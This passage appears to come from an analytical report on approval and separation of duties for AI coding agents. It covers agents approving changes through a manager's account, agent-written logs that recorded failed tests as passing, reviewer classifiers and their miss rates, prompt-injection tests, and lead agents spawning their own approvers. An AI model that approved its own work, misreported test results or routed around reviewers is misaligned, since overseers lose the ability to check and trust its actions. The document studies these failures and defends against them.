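The study covers one startup, one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks, so the 27% can't serve as an estimate for other companies. The rate would be zero at a firm whose lead personally approves everything and could be much higher at one with more delegation.

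Manji was also studying a system that the lead had built. The lead directed the agents, held the administrator rights, managed both engineers in the survey, and chose which incidents to record. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. The history of the protection settings comes partly from a change log that agents helped to write and that recorded failed tests as passing. Manji used that log only for dates and causes, and checked the results of the gate against GitHub's records. Outsiders can't repeat the matching because client confidentiality prevents the release of the code and transcripts. No auditor has yet assessed the evidence.

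These limits affect some findings more than others. A lead who wanted to flatter the company would be unlikely to publish that agents submitted all 86 of the lead's approvals, and the GitHub counts follow a stated procedure. How closely people read the code is much less certain, because the evidence is two engineers' answers to their manager's questions. The central problem doesn't depend on the sample size, because wherever an agent can submit approvals through a person's account, the platform can't distinguish them from the person's own.

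### Approvals with no decision behind them

At Bashi AI, somebody or something had at least decided to approve. Some products produce approvals without any decision at all.

In Claude Code's agent teams, a user can have a worker agent, called a teammate, plan before it changes anything. The user puts the lead agent into planning mode and asks it to start the teammate, which can only read while it plans. When the plan is ready, the teammate asks the lead for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code grants this request automatically as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan or the user getting a separate prompt. The teammate then leaves planning mode and starts work.

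The permission prompts still apply, so a person may have to approve the teammate's later edits and commands. This is a useful safeguard, but each prompt covers only one command or file edit, and each step of a bad plan can look reasonable by itself. If the user started the lead with the option that skips permission prompts, the teammates skip them too. The word "approved" is misleading because anyone who saw "plan approved" in the team's messages would reasonably assume that the lead had compared the plan with the task.

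Anthropic is stricter about approvals that agents pass on to one another. A teammate agent can't answer a permission prompt or consent on the user's behalf. In one mode, a classifier decides which actions need a person. If an agent reports that the user has approved something, the classifier treats that report as untrusted input. Bashi AI's arrangement made no such distinction, because GitHub received the relayed approval from the lead's own account.

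Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a newer product now in public beta, has a similar gap, which its manual describes. Teams write a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change. Teams can prevent this by letting Claude approve only after a review passes. The manual also warns that a change's author can count as one of the required approvers, so the person who opened the pull request may satisfy a policy that requires one person.

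### GitHub's rules for agents

GitHub's assistant, Copilot, can write and review pull requests, and GitHub has separate rules for each. Since September 2026, GitHub has let Copilot's approval substitute for a colleague's.

| Who approves | Does it count toward the required number? |
|---|---|
| Copilot, by default | No |
| Copilot, once administrators have allowed it | Yes, until someone adds a commit |
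| The person who asked Copilot to write the change | No |
| An agent using a colleague's account | Yes, as the colleague's approval |

By default, Copilot comments on a pull request and assesses whether it is ready, but neither affects whether the pull request can be merged. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced approvals that do, as a public preview. Administrators can allow or forbid these approvals for an enterprise, organisation or repository, and can limit them to certain files. GitHub's guide to the feature still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

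The rule for people who request work is stricter. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their own approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward any required number of approvals, and that another reviewer must approve it. An older version of the guide specifies that this applies to whoever asked Copilot to create the pull request, though that person can still submit an approval. The rule is sensible because the requester is in much the same position as the author, and could otherwise produce and approve a change with no second person involved.

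But neither guide specifies whether Copilot's own approval can count as the second one. If an administrator has enabled Copilot approvals, and they count for changes that Copilot wrote, one person could request a change and merge it without anyone else reviewing it. Teams that rely on the requester rule should test this case before they enable Copilot approvals.

The requester rule wouldn't have affected the 71 merges at Bashi AI, because a session acted for the approver and GitHub had no way to detect that. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes new data fields that explicitly identify Copilot's reviews and comments. These should help auditors, but only with agents that act under their own names.

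A pull request's author, or the author's agent, can also rewrite Copilot's review instructions in the same pull request, because Copilot reads the repository's custom instructions from the branch with the proposed changes, not from main. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to try out new instructions. It does little harm while Copilot only comments, but is riskier once Copilot's approval counts. Administrators could reduce the risk by excluding the instruction files from what Copilot may approve. Claude Approvals avoids this problem by reading its policy from the default branch, usually main.

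### The proposed remedies

Manji describes what an auditor would ask about a change, what the auditor could learn from GitHub, and what else a team with agents should record.

| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What the team should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The account, verdict and time | The session that submitted the approval, and whose decision it was |
| Did the team merge the approved version? | The approved commit and the final one | For a stack, the target of each merge and an approval of the combined version |
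| Did the tests pass first? | The result and times of each run | What the required check contained at the time |
| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Every past change to them, with the time and reason |
| Who merged it? | The account and time | The session or script, and the instruction behind it |

If an agent can write the record of a person's decision, the record can't be used as evidence that the person made it. Manji therefore recommends giving agents their own accounts and having people approve through accounts that no agent can use. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The rule that counts approvals also has to exclude agents, for example by accepting only reviewers on a list that contains only people. Only people should be able to change the protection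 settings, and permissions outside the model should enforce this.

Some of the other proposals concern the evidence. A team should decide which branches its gate covers and report results for each, since a single rate for the whole repository would have combined main, which had no failures, with the stack, which had six. It should run the recomputation on a schedule. It should require someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it, though Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub applies that option to routine branch updates. It should also state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that they had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone had read every line.

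The main remedy would have taken some of the lead's time, but probably not an unreasonable amount. The 71 merges fell within two weeks, so the lead would have had to approve about five more changes a day in person. Ensuring that the lead reviewed each change before approving it would be harder. People in the TeamBench sessions approved nearly everything, and a tired lead could approve all 71 changes without reading them. Separate accounts would show that a person had made the decision and whom to ask about it, but they wouldn't make the decision any better.

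Manji's checklist is almost entirely untested, because only one of its eight items, the rule that merge tools read the required check itself, was in place during the study. Three days after the study ended, agents were still working through the lead's account and the stack branches were still unprotected. The company planned to give agents separate accounts before its audit and to include a description of the approvals agents had submitted in the documents it gives the auditor.

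## Separate reviewing agents in place of human approval

At Bashi AI, agents approved code through a person's account, and the records listed the person as the approver. Some coding products now openly assign approval to an agent. One agent does the work, and a second agent, which does none of it, approves or denies the risky actions the first one requests. The second agent is a monitor that can stop an action but can't substitute one of its own.

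### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where software outside the model limits what it can do. By default it can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It has to ask permission for anything more. These requests used to go to the user, and many users avoided them by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Auto-review sends the requests to a separate reviewing agent instead.

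OpenAI's *Auto-review* manual lists what triggers a review, including requests to run commands outside the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits to files outside the permitted folders, and visits to new websites. The manual calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox and the set of actions that need approval stay the same.

The reviewer gets the exact action and a shortened transcript of the session. The transcript usually includes the user's messages, the agent's progress updates, and relevant tool requests and results, but it leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

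Suppose a user asks Codex to add next year's tax rates to an online shop. Codex edits the shop's code without review, because the files are in the project folder. It then asks to download the rates from a government website, and the reviewer approves. The import fails, so Codex asks to upload the error log, which contains customers' addresses, to a public debugging site. The reviewer denies the upload because it would send private data to an untrusted destination.

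Codex receives the reason for the denial and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must either continue by a much safer route, such as reading the log locally, or stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, Codex aborts the turn, which limits repeated attempts to get something through. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

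Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI uses a separate model call to decide whether to approve an agent's action. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Separating that decision also makes the approval policy easier to test, monitor and improve.

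### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

To show how this works in practice, Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all 720 would have done so with manual approval. The ratios vary with the environment and the sandbox settings.

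The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw. That could look like a rubber stamp, or like a sign that the agent behaves well, but the rate supports neither conclusion. It depends on how many requests were dangerous in the first place. These three invented reviewers each deny seven requests out of 720:

| Dangerous requests | Dangerous and denied | Harmless but denied | Dangerous but approved |
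|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 7 | 0 | 63 |

One reviewer is wrong every time it denies an action, another makes no mistakes, and a third misses 90% of dangerous actions. Telling them apart requires their recall, the share of dangerous actions that each one denies. Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI measured recall on test sets that include many synthetic cases.

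- For overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, recall was 90.3%. These included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.
- For prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page hijack the agent, recall was 99.3%. It fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block.
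- On the hard version of MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so a rejection that came too late would still count.

If the reviewer also caught 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use, its seven denials would imply at most about eight dangerous requests, and it would have approved fewer than one per 10,000 actions. But if it caught only 20%, there could have been 35 dangerous requests, of which it approved 28. The safety case therefore depends on whether the test results carry over to real use.

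OpenAI also ran the reviewer on requests that its own staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. So the reviewer seldom blocks requests that staff approve, but this agreement is good evidence of safety only if the staff reviewed those requests attentively.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. As with the Codex reviewer, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known.

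A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

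Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only six. People and models seem to overlook some of the same dangers, at least when the people are tired.

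The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and had little to lose. A developer would probably check a command more carefully if it targeted their company's live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and doesn't report how often the testers and auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment.

Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

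Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. This setting permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards turned off.

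### How much the reviewer should read

Auto mode, now the starting mode for most Claude Code sessions, gives its reviewer less information than Codex does. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them.

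The classifier uses a quick filter to flag anything suspicious, then a second stage to reason about what was flagged. On 10,000 real tool requests by Anthropic staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

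Auto mode's classifier also checks work that one agent delegates to another. A subagent receives the lead agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so whatever the lead asks for looks as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task when the lead delegates it, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It also checks the subagent's actions before the results go back to the lead, though at that point it can only add a warning.

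### Requests that leave the limits unclear

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only that user's files, but the request doesn't include that limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

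| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

This table isn't enough to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, and only 24 of Claude Code's were out of scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that excluded them appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a person who hadn't made the request would have done badly too. But the user who made it would know whose files they meant, so even a fallible human approver has information that the reviewing agent lacks.

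Using a stronger model from the same developer as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with the stronger model, compared with 77 with the usual one. Claude Code's approvals fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Stating the limits in the request worked much better, and none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated the tasks that way.

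Even when the limits are stated, the reviewer makes fewer mistakes if it can see tool results. Models following Qwen Code's review procedure approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, because a command to cancel a numbered job doesn't show whose job it is. They approved 4% when they could. Anthropic hides tool results from the reviewer, which protects against injected instructions but makes it harder to notice that the agent has picked the wrong target.

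Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but still approved 16, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. This is close to the intended policy. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that the reviewer can approve an action because the risk is low, or a risky one because the user has sufficiently authorised it. An approval therefore doesn't always mean that the user wanted the action.

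### Is the reviewer a second party?

One position is that approval by a tired human separates duties in name only, because the person whose approval is logged may not have read the command. Anthropic's experiment supports this view, and TeamBench's human verifiers also approved nearly everything. If such an approver is the realistic alternative, a narrow reviewing agent is an improvement even if it isn't fully independent, because it examines each request and has no task of its own to finish.

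The opposing view is that a reviewer from the same developer as the agent isn't a second party. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used one model as both agent and reviewer, while Claude Code and Codex each used two models from the same company. Models from one company tend to make the same errors, so the reviewer may miss the agent's mistakes.

OpenAI has discussed this problem for a different feature, Codex's code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code writer and code reviewer as the same underlying model with different tasks. The team therefore watches for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often a review comment leads the author to change the code. Authors made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by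 Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. The team considers these rates similar enough to be reassuring.

That measure can't reveal a fault that writer and reviewer both overlook, because the reviewer never comments on it. In another of their tests, which used bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Shared blind spots would produce that pattern, although Codex's bugs may just be harder to find.

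Still, a reviewer from the same developer can stop many attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with permission checks off, so auto mode had few attacks to stop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

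The objection about shared errors seems strongest when both agents have to interpret the same vague request. It is weaker when an action is obviously dangerous, such as sending a password file to an unknown website, because the reviewer can object to that even if it interprets the task the same way as the first agent.

### Who is accountable

A reviewing agent can't be held to account, even if it is reliable. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes as a user who chose auto mode before it was the default and accepted that any failure "was on me". However, the default also applies to people who never made that choice.

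Logs help with part of this problem. Codex can export the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results, so investigators can find out what the user asked for and whether the reviewer approved a harmful action. But they can't discipline the reviewer, and the user may never have known about the approval request.

A company could make the person who sets the approval policy responsible for its results. That person would resemble Clark and Wilson's certifier, who vouches for a procedure without approving each transaction. They would have to check a sample of approved actions to do the job properly. Codex lets companies write part of the reviewer's policy, and Claude Code lets administrators turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

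Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further and applied a similar idea to finished code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides, after automated reviews and tests, whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need human approval. The team aims to merge most changes with at most one human involved, who can be the author, so many changes may involve no second person. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, though reversals count only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

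### What the reviewer doesn't see

OpenAI doesn't claim that Auto-review guarantees security. During testing, people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

Auto-review also reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it never examined 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot. In the tax example, Codex could apply the wrong rate to every product without triggering a review. OpenAI warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends additional checks, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning.

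Even an action that reaches a reviewer may not look dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The same command deletes only temporary files in one project, but in another an altered build script makes it delete the source code.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. In Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They replaced the classifier with a system that ran each command in an isolated container and gave the same OpenAI model a report of what had changed. If the model blocked the command, the system restored the container to its earlier state. The share of dangerous tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%,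 and the system blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. Each command's trial run had no network access, because restoring the container can't bring back data that has already left it.

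## Enforcing the separation outside the model

A reviewing agent is still a model, so it can misread a request or accept a bad justification for it. Some recent designs leave fewer decisions to models by using ordinary software to hold the permissions and block forbidden actions, regardless of the model's output.

Suppose a theatre cancels Friday's performance and asks an agent to refund the ticket holders. The agent has to read the bookings, write a file of refunds and send it to the bank. The theatre wants its box-office manager to approve the file before any money leaves.

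### An instruction is not a permission

Telling the agent to get approval first may not be enough for the theatre. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested three models from different developers, instructing each to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times, and together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

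That figure overstates how often the models disobeyed. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission to go ahead, assuming that an unattended agent would answer its own question, so a model that asked for approval as instructed could count as a failure. The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the five decisions on a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

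*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what models requested separately from what the tool carried out. The tool would carry out a protected action, such as paying an expense claim, only if the request came with valid signatures. When the signatures were invalid, two of the models requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, and the tool carried out none of these requests. The tool's design guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence about the models' behavior. A permission is useful because its effect doesn't depend on how often the model follows instructions.

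The tool has to be the only route to the action. If the theatre's agent also has the password for the online bank account, it can bypass the signature check on the payment tool.

### Fixing the plan before the work starts

In a plan-then-execute system, one component writes the whole plan before another carries out any of it. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, give detailed advice on building one. The planner is a model that turns the user's request into a structured list, with a description and a required tool for each step. The theatre's plan might be:

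1. Read Friday's bookings (read-only access to the bookings database).
2. Work out each refund (calculator).
3. Write `refunds.csv` (file writer).
4. Send `refunds.csv` to the bank (payment tool).

Ordinary software then goes through the list and gives the executor one step at a time, with only the tool for that step. While the executor is calculating refunds, it can't send money, because it doesn't have the payment tool. The planner may need no tools at all, and without them it can't start doing the work itself the way the lead agent did in the website example.

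The planner also finishes before the executor reads any outside text, so an instruction hidden in a booking's comments can't add a payment to the plan. But a fixed plan doesn't protect the data passed between steps, so the instruction may still affect what the executor writes in `refunds.csv`, which step 4 will send.

A verifier, which can be a person, another model or a set of rules, can read the plan before execution starts. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an automated verifier a different prompt or model from the planner's. In some systems the planner makes the corrections the verifier asks for, and in others a "refiner" does. Either way, the verifier doesn't have to correct the plan itself, though it should read the corrected version. For high-stakes work, they recommend that an expert approve the whole plan, because careful supervision of each step can't fix a bad plan. But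 they also cite research in which people trusted plans that were convincing but wrong.

Suppose the executor discovers at step 2 that 30 customers paid with gift vouchers, so they have no card to refund. An agent that plans one step at a time could try something else. With a fixed plan, the executor has to stop, or the software has to send the planner the results so far and request a new plan.

The new plan is less protected than the first, because the planner has now seen results that may contain hostile text. It is safer to send the new plan to the verifier and cancel any approval of the old one. The software could also limit what the planner learns, for example by reporting only "no card on file: 30 bookings".

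The tool limits also depend on someone setting them. In CrewAI, one of the frameworks in the guide, a task's tool list overrides the agent's, but a task without a list gets all of the agent's tools.

### Four roles and one file

Jing's architecture puts four roles between the agent's request and the operating system. The design is named after the historical Chinese government, in which one department drafted, a second reviewed and a third executed.

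- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate applies fixed rules and answers "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Ask" means that a person has to approve on the spot, and silence counts as a refusal.
- The executor checks the approval again and then runs the action.
- The auditor regularly reads the log of decisions and actions, and reports anything unresolved. It has no part in deciding what runs.

The gate, its rules and the log are stored where the agent has no write access. The agent can submit an action as a structured request that names an operation from a fixed list, gives the exact path of each file, and puts the other details in set fields. The gate can check such a request more easily than a shell command, because there are many ways to write the same command and a rule that matches one may miss another.

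When a request involves a file, the approval covers the exact bytes of that file. Suppose `refunds.csv` has 180 rows and a total of $8,640. The agent asks to "send the refunds for Friday's cancelled performance", and the manager agrees. The agent then notices a formatting mistake and regenerates the file, but the new version lists the group bookings twice and totals $11,200. If the approval covered only the description, it would still apply to the new file, and the theatre would pay out $2,560 too much.

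In Jing's design, the gate computes a hash of the file when it decides. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's entire contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The executor computes the hash again just before it acts. The new `refunds.csv` has a different hash, so the executor doesn't send it, and the manager has to look at the new version. The approval also works only once, so the agent can't use it to send the same file again.

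Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. The first version hashed the request but not the file, and in two of seven tests that changed the file after approval, the system deleted a decoy file. After the file's hash was added, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

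A single-use approval doesn't always prevent a double payment. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and obtain a second approval for the same file. Each approval works only once, but the customers get two refunds. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore proposes a lasting record that identifies the action itself, whichever approval the agent presents.

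### How well the four roles worked

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases and ran it on several versions of the system. The main measure was how many of 117 harmful attempts to get around the rules succeeded.

| Version | Harmful attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The full design without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| The full design with a sandbox | 7.7% |

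The operating-system sandbox accounts for the entire final drop, from 36 successes to 9. Much of the protection therefore came from an ordinary limit on where a program can write, not from the division into roles.

The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the harmful commands against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close partly by luck, because the model had predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, and none of those were the five that did. The evidence that the sandbox helps overall is stronger. In a comparison of 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off, 45 ran only when it was off, and none ran only when it was on.

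The complete system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), although the gate itself refused none of them. The gate allowed work in some places where the sandbox didn't permit writing, so developers could probably avoid many of these refusals by giving both the same list of permitted locations.

Jing, the study's only author, designed both the system and the benchmark, which ran on one Windows computer. In the tests, Jing assumes that the governed agent is hostile but excludes agents that collude with one another. This omission is serious because collusion is the main way to defeat a design based on separate parties.

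### What the approver needs to see

A hash guarantees that the executor sends the file the manager approved, but not that the file is correct. If the first `refunds.csv` had already contained the duplicates, and the manager had read only the agent's description, the hash would have matched and the executor would have sent the duplicates.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) say in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects something only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it applies to exactly the action that runs. They compare this to a European rule for online payments, under which the payer's security code is valid only for the amount and payee on the screen. Four of the eight agent systems they could check on this point let the action change after approval.

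Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They caught 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when trusted software generated the description from the actual request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

A person reviewing an agent's request may need to see more than the exact request. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies individual invoices into `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the file name looks harmless. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the user's limit and the earlier step of copying the invoices.

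In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
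| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers also had no stake in the outcome, so the rates may not apply to people guarding their own money. Still, reviewers who saw only the exact action approved more than two in five unsafe requests. The box-office manager would also need the file's contents, the theatre's original request, and an explanation of how the agent calculated the amounts.

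### L3M: writing, approving and running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that applies separation of duties to permissions. The system, also called L3M, runs the agents and carries out their requests. When an agent starts, L3M issues a digital token for each kind of access the agent has, such as writing to one folder or contacting one website. The tools need these tokens to work, and the agent can't make its own. Hostile text may still persuade the model to request access the agent wasn't given, but the request will fail because there is no token for it.

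L3M borrows a rule from computer memory, where a protected area can be writable or executable but not both. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval is a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. If any of these files changes, the approval lapses.

Larger projects can use two agents: a builder that writes and compiles the program but can't run it, and a runner that runs it but can't change it. Compiling can itself execute code, so the builder still needs a sandbox. L3M supports this arrangement but doesn't require it, so a user can still give one agent both private files and unrestricted internet access.

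An agent can start child agents and give them some of its own authority, but never more than it has. If it tries to give more, L3M refuses the whole request. It also can't grant authority to itself. Eisenach and colleagues proved these limits mathematically for the code that checks the grants. The proofs don't cover permissions that a person widens later, or show that the person's choices were sensible. The limits also depend on nobody giving the agent L3M's broadest permission, which includes an unrestricted shell that could reach the files that record the agent's own authority.

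By default, a model reviews any action that L3M can't undo and that isn't already limited by a token. The reviewer has no tools, so it can't take over the work. It can object and suggest a safer way to do the same thing. The agent can then accept the suggestion, withdraw the request, or defend it. If the agent and reviewer still disagree, L3M asks a person, or refuses the action if nobody is there. Eisenach and colleagues don't count this review as a security boundary, because a reviewer can be wrong and the agent's explanation can leave things out.

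### An approver that works for the requester

All these designs can fail if the agent that needs an approval controls the agent that gives it. Suppose the theatre requires a second agent to approve `refunds.csv`. The lead agent can start other agents, so it starts one as the approver and tells it to check that every row has a name, an amount and an account number. The new agent finds all three in every row and approves the file, which still contains duplicates.

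When a lead agent starts another agent to approve its work, the approver has its own account and context, and the log shows two parties. But the lead chooses the approver, tells it what to look for and decides what evidence it sees. Making and approving are then no longer separate, although no single agent does both. Jing quotes an industry analysis by Kovrr, which points out that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". If the lead's instructions require an approval and it can start agents, this may be the quickest way to finish the job, so it can happen without bad intentions.

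A human assistant in the same position might refuse to sign for fear of blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that threats such as dismissal or liability don't apply to agents. The lead can also replace an approver that refuses, and each replacement gives the faulty file another chance of approval, just as repeated attempts can get an unsafe action past a monitor.

Zhu and colleagues offer a way to measure the protection. Their "authority cut" is the smallest number of independently controlled signers who can together authorise an action:

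authority cut = the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough

The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if any two of three signers are enough. It counts signers rather than agents, and it is invalid if signers share credentials. By the same reasoning, two approvers that take orders from the lead shouldn't count as two. A high cut doesn't guarantee that an approved claim is true. In one test, a false claim could pass the gate with enough signatures from compromised signers.

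L3M's rule on grants blocks one version of the problem, since an agent that has no authority to approve refunds can't give that authority to a child. But an agent authorized to approve other agents' work could pass that authority to a child and have the child approve the parent's work. The rule also doesn't stop an agent from influencing an existing approver if it can write that approver's instructions.

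The theatre can avoid this by having software outside the lead's control choose the approver and send it the original request and the file. The approver's instructions should come from the theatre, and the lead shouldn't be able to edit them or replace an approver that rejects the file. The gate could also extend Nash and Poland's check on names by rejecting an approval from any agent that the author started, directly or through other agents. The gate would need a reliable record of which agent started which. *AGENTCAP* (2026) has something close to such a record. Each agent that passes on authority signs the transfer, and the system checks the whole chain.

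Delegation shouldn't remove the need for a person's approval either. Under a rule in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), if any agent in a chain needs approval for an action, every agent in the chain needs approval for it. The lead therefore can't avoid asking the manager by having another agent send the file.

### What enforcement costs

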